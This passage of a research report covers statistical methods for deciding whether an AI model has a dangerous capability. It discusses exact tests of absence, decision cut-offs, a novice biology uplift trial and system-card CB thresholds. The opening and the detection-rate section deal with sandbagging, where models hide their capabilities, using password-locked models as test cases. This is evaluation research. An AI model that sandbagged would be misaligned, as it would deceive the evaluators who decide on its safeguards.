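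The contest gives a rough figure in between. Fine-tuning on one demonstration worked on both sandbagging models. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, two successes out of two give an expected failure rate of 25%. The probability that the model is capable is then 2.6%. Eleven successes out of eleven would lower the expected failure rate to 8%, but Le and colleagues made their eleven locked models in much the same way, so these count as fewer than eleven independent cases. The 10% chance of sandbagging has to come from other evidence, such as tests of untampered models, and is mostly a judgement.

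Researchers could also use password-locked models to test a complete posterior, which nobody seems to have done. They could lock ten models whose true abilities are spread as the simulator's prior assumes, and give them to evaluators who don't have the passwords. The evaluators would run a small campaign on each model and report a 95% interval for its latent capability. If such intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, three or more of the ten would miss it in only about 1% of experiments. If they contained it only half the time, three or more would miss it in about 95% of experiments. Ten models would therefore be enough to expose badly overconfident intervals, at least for the kind of hiding the researchers had planted.

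## Using the estimate to judge a capability threshold

Developers' safety policies often specify a level of capability at which the developer will add safeguards or withhold a model. A posterior gives the probability that a model is above that level, but someone still has to decide how high that probability can be before the developer acts.

### When to act

Let p be the probability that a model's latent capability exceeds the threshold. If the developer restricts the model, there is a 1 − p chance that the restriction was unnecessary (a false alarm). If it doesn't, there is a chance p that it has released a dangerous model without protection (a miss). Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

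p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

where C is the cost of each mistake. Rearranging this gives the rule, which is to act when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off probability is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 10 times as bad, the cut-off is about 9%. Evaluations can't determine this ratio, because it depends on how people weigh safety against the benefits of a release. The ratio also differs between safeguards. Blocking some biology questions takes less away from users than withholding the whole model, so a developer should be willing to do it at a lower probability.

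With a cut-off near 2%, the release decision can depend on the assumption about elicitation. In the earlier example of ten failed runs, the probability was 0.9% if elicitation always works, which would allow release, but 5.4% if elicitation has a 20% chance of failing, which would block release.

The developer can also pay for more tests, but they are only worth it if they might change the decision. With the probability at 5.4%, more runs with the same scaffold are useless, because they can't bring it below the 4.8% limit. The second team described earlier, with its own 20% chance of failed elicitation, could help. If its ten runs all failed too, as they would about 78% of the time, the probability would fall to 1.3% and the developer could release the model without restrictions. After allowing for the remaining risk of a miss, the second team is worth hiring if it costs less than about 27%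 of the cost of a false alarm. Adaptive tests, by contrast, use tasks chosen to narrow the ability estimate, even when that can't change the decision.

### Tests of absence that need no prior

An evaluator can run an exact test of absence without a prior by choosing a worrying success rate p₀ and calculating the probability that a model with that rate would fail all n independent runs, which is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. If this probability is 5% or less, n failures exclude p₀ at 95% confidence. Excluding a 5% success rate takes 59 runs, and excluding 1% takes 299. Ten failures exclude only rates above 26%.

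| Success rate to exclude | Runs needed with no successes | With one success | With no successes, when testing ten capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 528 |

The last column is for an evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model on any of the ten capabilities. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which allows each test a tenth of the usual error.

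*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) develops exact tests and corrections like these for AI evaluations. It applies them to published data and finds that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the evaluators did too few runs to support the accompanying policy claims.

A small test can also fail a model whose success rate is below the threshold. If the threshold is 5% and the test allows no successes in 59 runs, a model with a true success rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing. A test that allows up to two successes in 124 runs is about as unlikely to pass a model with a 5% rate, but it passes the 1% model 87% of the time.

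Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of runs with a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after each run and stops once it is high or low enough to decide. Suppose again that the worrying rate is 5% and a harmless model succeeds 1% of the time. Each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of "harmless" by 1.04, and each success divides it by 5. If the evaluator clears the model when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of wrongly clearing a model with the worrying rate is at most 5%. Clearing the model takes 73 runs with no successes, or 113 with one. A lower limit on the ratio lets the evaluator stop early if the model succeeds too often. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent.

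The 95% confidence is calculated without a prior, so it is not the probability that the model is harmless, though people can easily misread it as implying a 5% probability of danger. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds on 5% of runs and a harmless one never does. After 59 failures, the probability that the model is dangerous is 1.2% if the prior probability was 20%, and 4.6% if it was 50%. With a 2% cut-off, the same 59 runs would justify releasing the first model and restricting the second, so the decision depends on a prior even though the test does not use one.

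Kaur combines the two approaches by using the prior and how bad each error is to calculate how strong the evidence from a clean record must be. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the prior odds are even, the clean record must be 100 times less probable from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 0.5% then takes 915 prompts, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204.

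All these figures assume independent runs. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between runs within a cluster. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, 59 runs count as about 31, which would exclude only rates above roughly 9%. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last, has run only one independent trial. A simulator can include this dependence, but if it doesn't, the posterior will also be too narrow.

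Elicitation is a more serious problem for the exact test, because the test applies only to the success rate at the campaign's settings. A model with a broken scaffold could easily fail 299 times. A posterior has the same weakness if its simulator leaves out the elicitation shortfall. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and reporting how often it succeeds. If the model under evaluation is sandbagging and the control isn't, the control's result will make the procedure look better than it is.

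### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

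The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant difference but couldn't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have produced about 45 completions instead of nine. A simulator built around those rates would have been seriously mismatched to the trial's results.

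After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

These posteriors are more useful for making a decision than the significance test. If they are roughly bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubles success on a typical task, and about a 7% chance that it does so on the core sequence. A developer whose threshold was a doubling, and who considered a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, should have added safeguards despite the non-significant result.

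A simulator that followed participants from step to step could have used more of the data than the nine completions. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. The simulator could also include an elicitation shortfall for the users. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, so the size of this shortfall is unclear. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because better models and tools have since appeared.

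### A biology threshold in a system card

Developers publish reports called system cards with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident either way. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2.

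The evidence on CB-2 was mixed. On a test of modelling and designing RNA sequences, with eight attempts, the model beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people at design and the 90th at prediction. Experts who tried to plan attacks with its help were less impressed. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, the biologists' median rating was 2, one of three chemistry experts gave it 0, and no expert gave it 4. The experts found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor, and only a specialist would catch some of its mistakes. Anthropic based its judgement mainly on these weaknesses and gave no probability.

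A posterior would have shown how much the conclusion depends on the experts' ability to recognise a CB-2 model. Suppose each of eight experts would independently give such a model the top rating 30% of the time, and the prior probability of CB-2 was 20%. With no top ratings, the probability falls to 1.4%. If each expert would give the top rating only 15% of the time, it falls only to 6.4%, which is above the 2% cut-off. Nobody has a CB-2 model to use as a positive control, but evaluators could perhaps put a world-leading specialist behind the chat window and see how often the experts gave the top rating.

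The experts' ratings also weren't fully independent, because the experts generally used the same earlier version of the model, with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced, an elicitation shortfall that would affect every rating. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that Anthropic reported no outside check. It also estimates that the people who did the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources.

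A posterior wouldn't have determined where CB-2 lies on an ability scale. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that thresholds can be fairly abstract and that evaluators often have to test proxies, such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. The calculation should therefore include uncertainty about the threshold's position too. If a model's estimated ability is one unit below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it has about a 2% chance of being over the threshold. If the threshold's position is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 19%.

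Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5.1 the stricter biology safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Adding safeguards below the threshold fits the decision rule, because a measure with few drawbacks should have a low cut-off. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this explicit, with warning levels based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks in making a weapon.

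### Noticing a rising capability in time

Developers often judge a new model by comparing it with the last one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which had shown modest gains over Mythos 5. Several modest gains can add up to cross a threshold even when each comparison shows only a small change.

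Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how testing effort affects the chance of noticing. They put dangers on a single scale y and give the tests a sensitivity r(y) at each level. When a model's true level is y and the threshold is y\*, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du),

with the integral running from y\* to y. The tests that matter are therefore the ones just above the threshold, up to the model's true level. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, a model one unit over the threshold has a 39% chance of being caught. With a sensitivity of 2, the chance is 86%.

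In their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and capability rises by one unit per period. With the more sensitive of two sets of tests, evaluators notice the crossing after an average of 0.5 periods. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they take an average of 1.5 periods and miss the crossing altogether almost 10% of the time. If the weaker tests become much less sensitive above level 6, for instance because there was no money to build harder ones, the chance of a miss rises to 40%. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%.

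The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, but it shows that a testing campaign can track capability closely up to the threshold and still miss the crossing. However, concentrating all the effort above the threshold gives developers little warning that an AI model is approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between harder tests and tests near the current frontier. They also note that sandbagging could lower the tests' sensitivity at the most dangerous levels.

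*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes safety buffers, which trigger action some way below the threshold because evaluators can't test constantly. A posterior can help set their size. Suppose the standard deviation of the ability estimate is 0.5 and developers expect their model to gain 0.5 units before the next evaluation. To keep the chance of an unnoticed crossing below 2%, they should act once the estimate is within about 1.5 units of the threshold. If the standard deviation is 1, the buffer has to be about 2.6 units. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly argues, without giving numbers, that evaluators should be less confident that a model lacks a capability as its results approach a threshold.

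### Whether a probability helps

One reason to state a probability is that developers already act on one. A developer that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm and releases a model without extra safeguards is acting as though the chance of danger is below 2%. If it publishes the figure, others can question the prior, the relative weight of the two errors and the assumed shortfall separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Anthropic's latest model falls short of CB-2, but calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have triggered the threshold. A developer that fixed a cut-off and a simulator before testing could tell him which results would have done so.

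The main argument against using the estimate this way builds on Barnett and Thiergart's point about elicitation. A figure such as 1.4% looks like a measurement even when it rests largely on a guess about how much capability the elicitation missed, and busy officials may overlook that. A developer that wants to release its model could also choose a prior that puts the probability just below the cut-off.

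Checking whether such small probabilities were right would also take a long time. If evaluators gave each of 30 models a 2% chance of being dangerous and none turned out to be, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% by the exact test. This check also assumes that someone eventually learns what each model could do.

These objections are stronger against publishing a single number than against doing the calculation. Evaluators can report the probability under several plausible shortfalls, and have someone other than the developer choose the range and the costs before the runs begin. If all the probabilities fall on the same side of the cut-off, the exact figure doesn't matter. If they fall on both sides, as in the ten-failures example, the evaluators should report that the runs haven't settled the question, and further money should go to better elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart's distinction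 suggests that the range can be narrower for misuse, where evaluators need to consider only what people could draw out of a model. For a model acting on its own, they have to allow for abilities that no human has managed to elicit.
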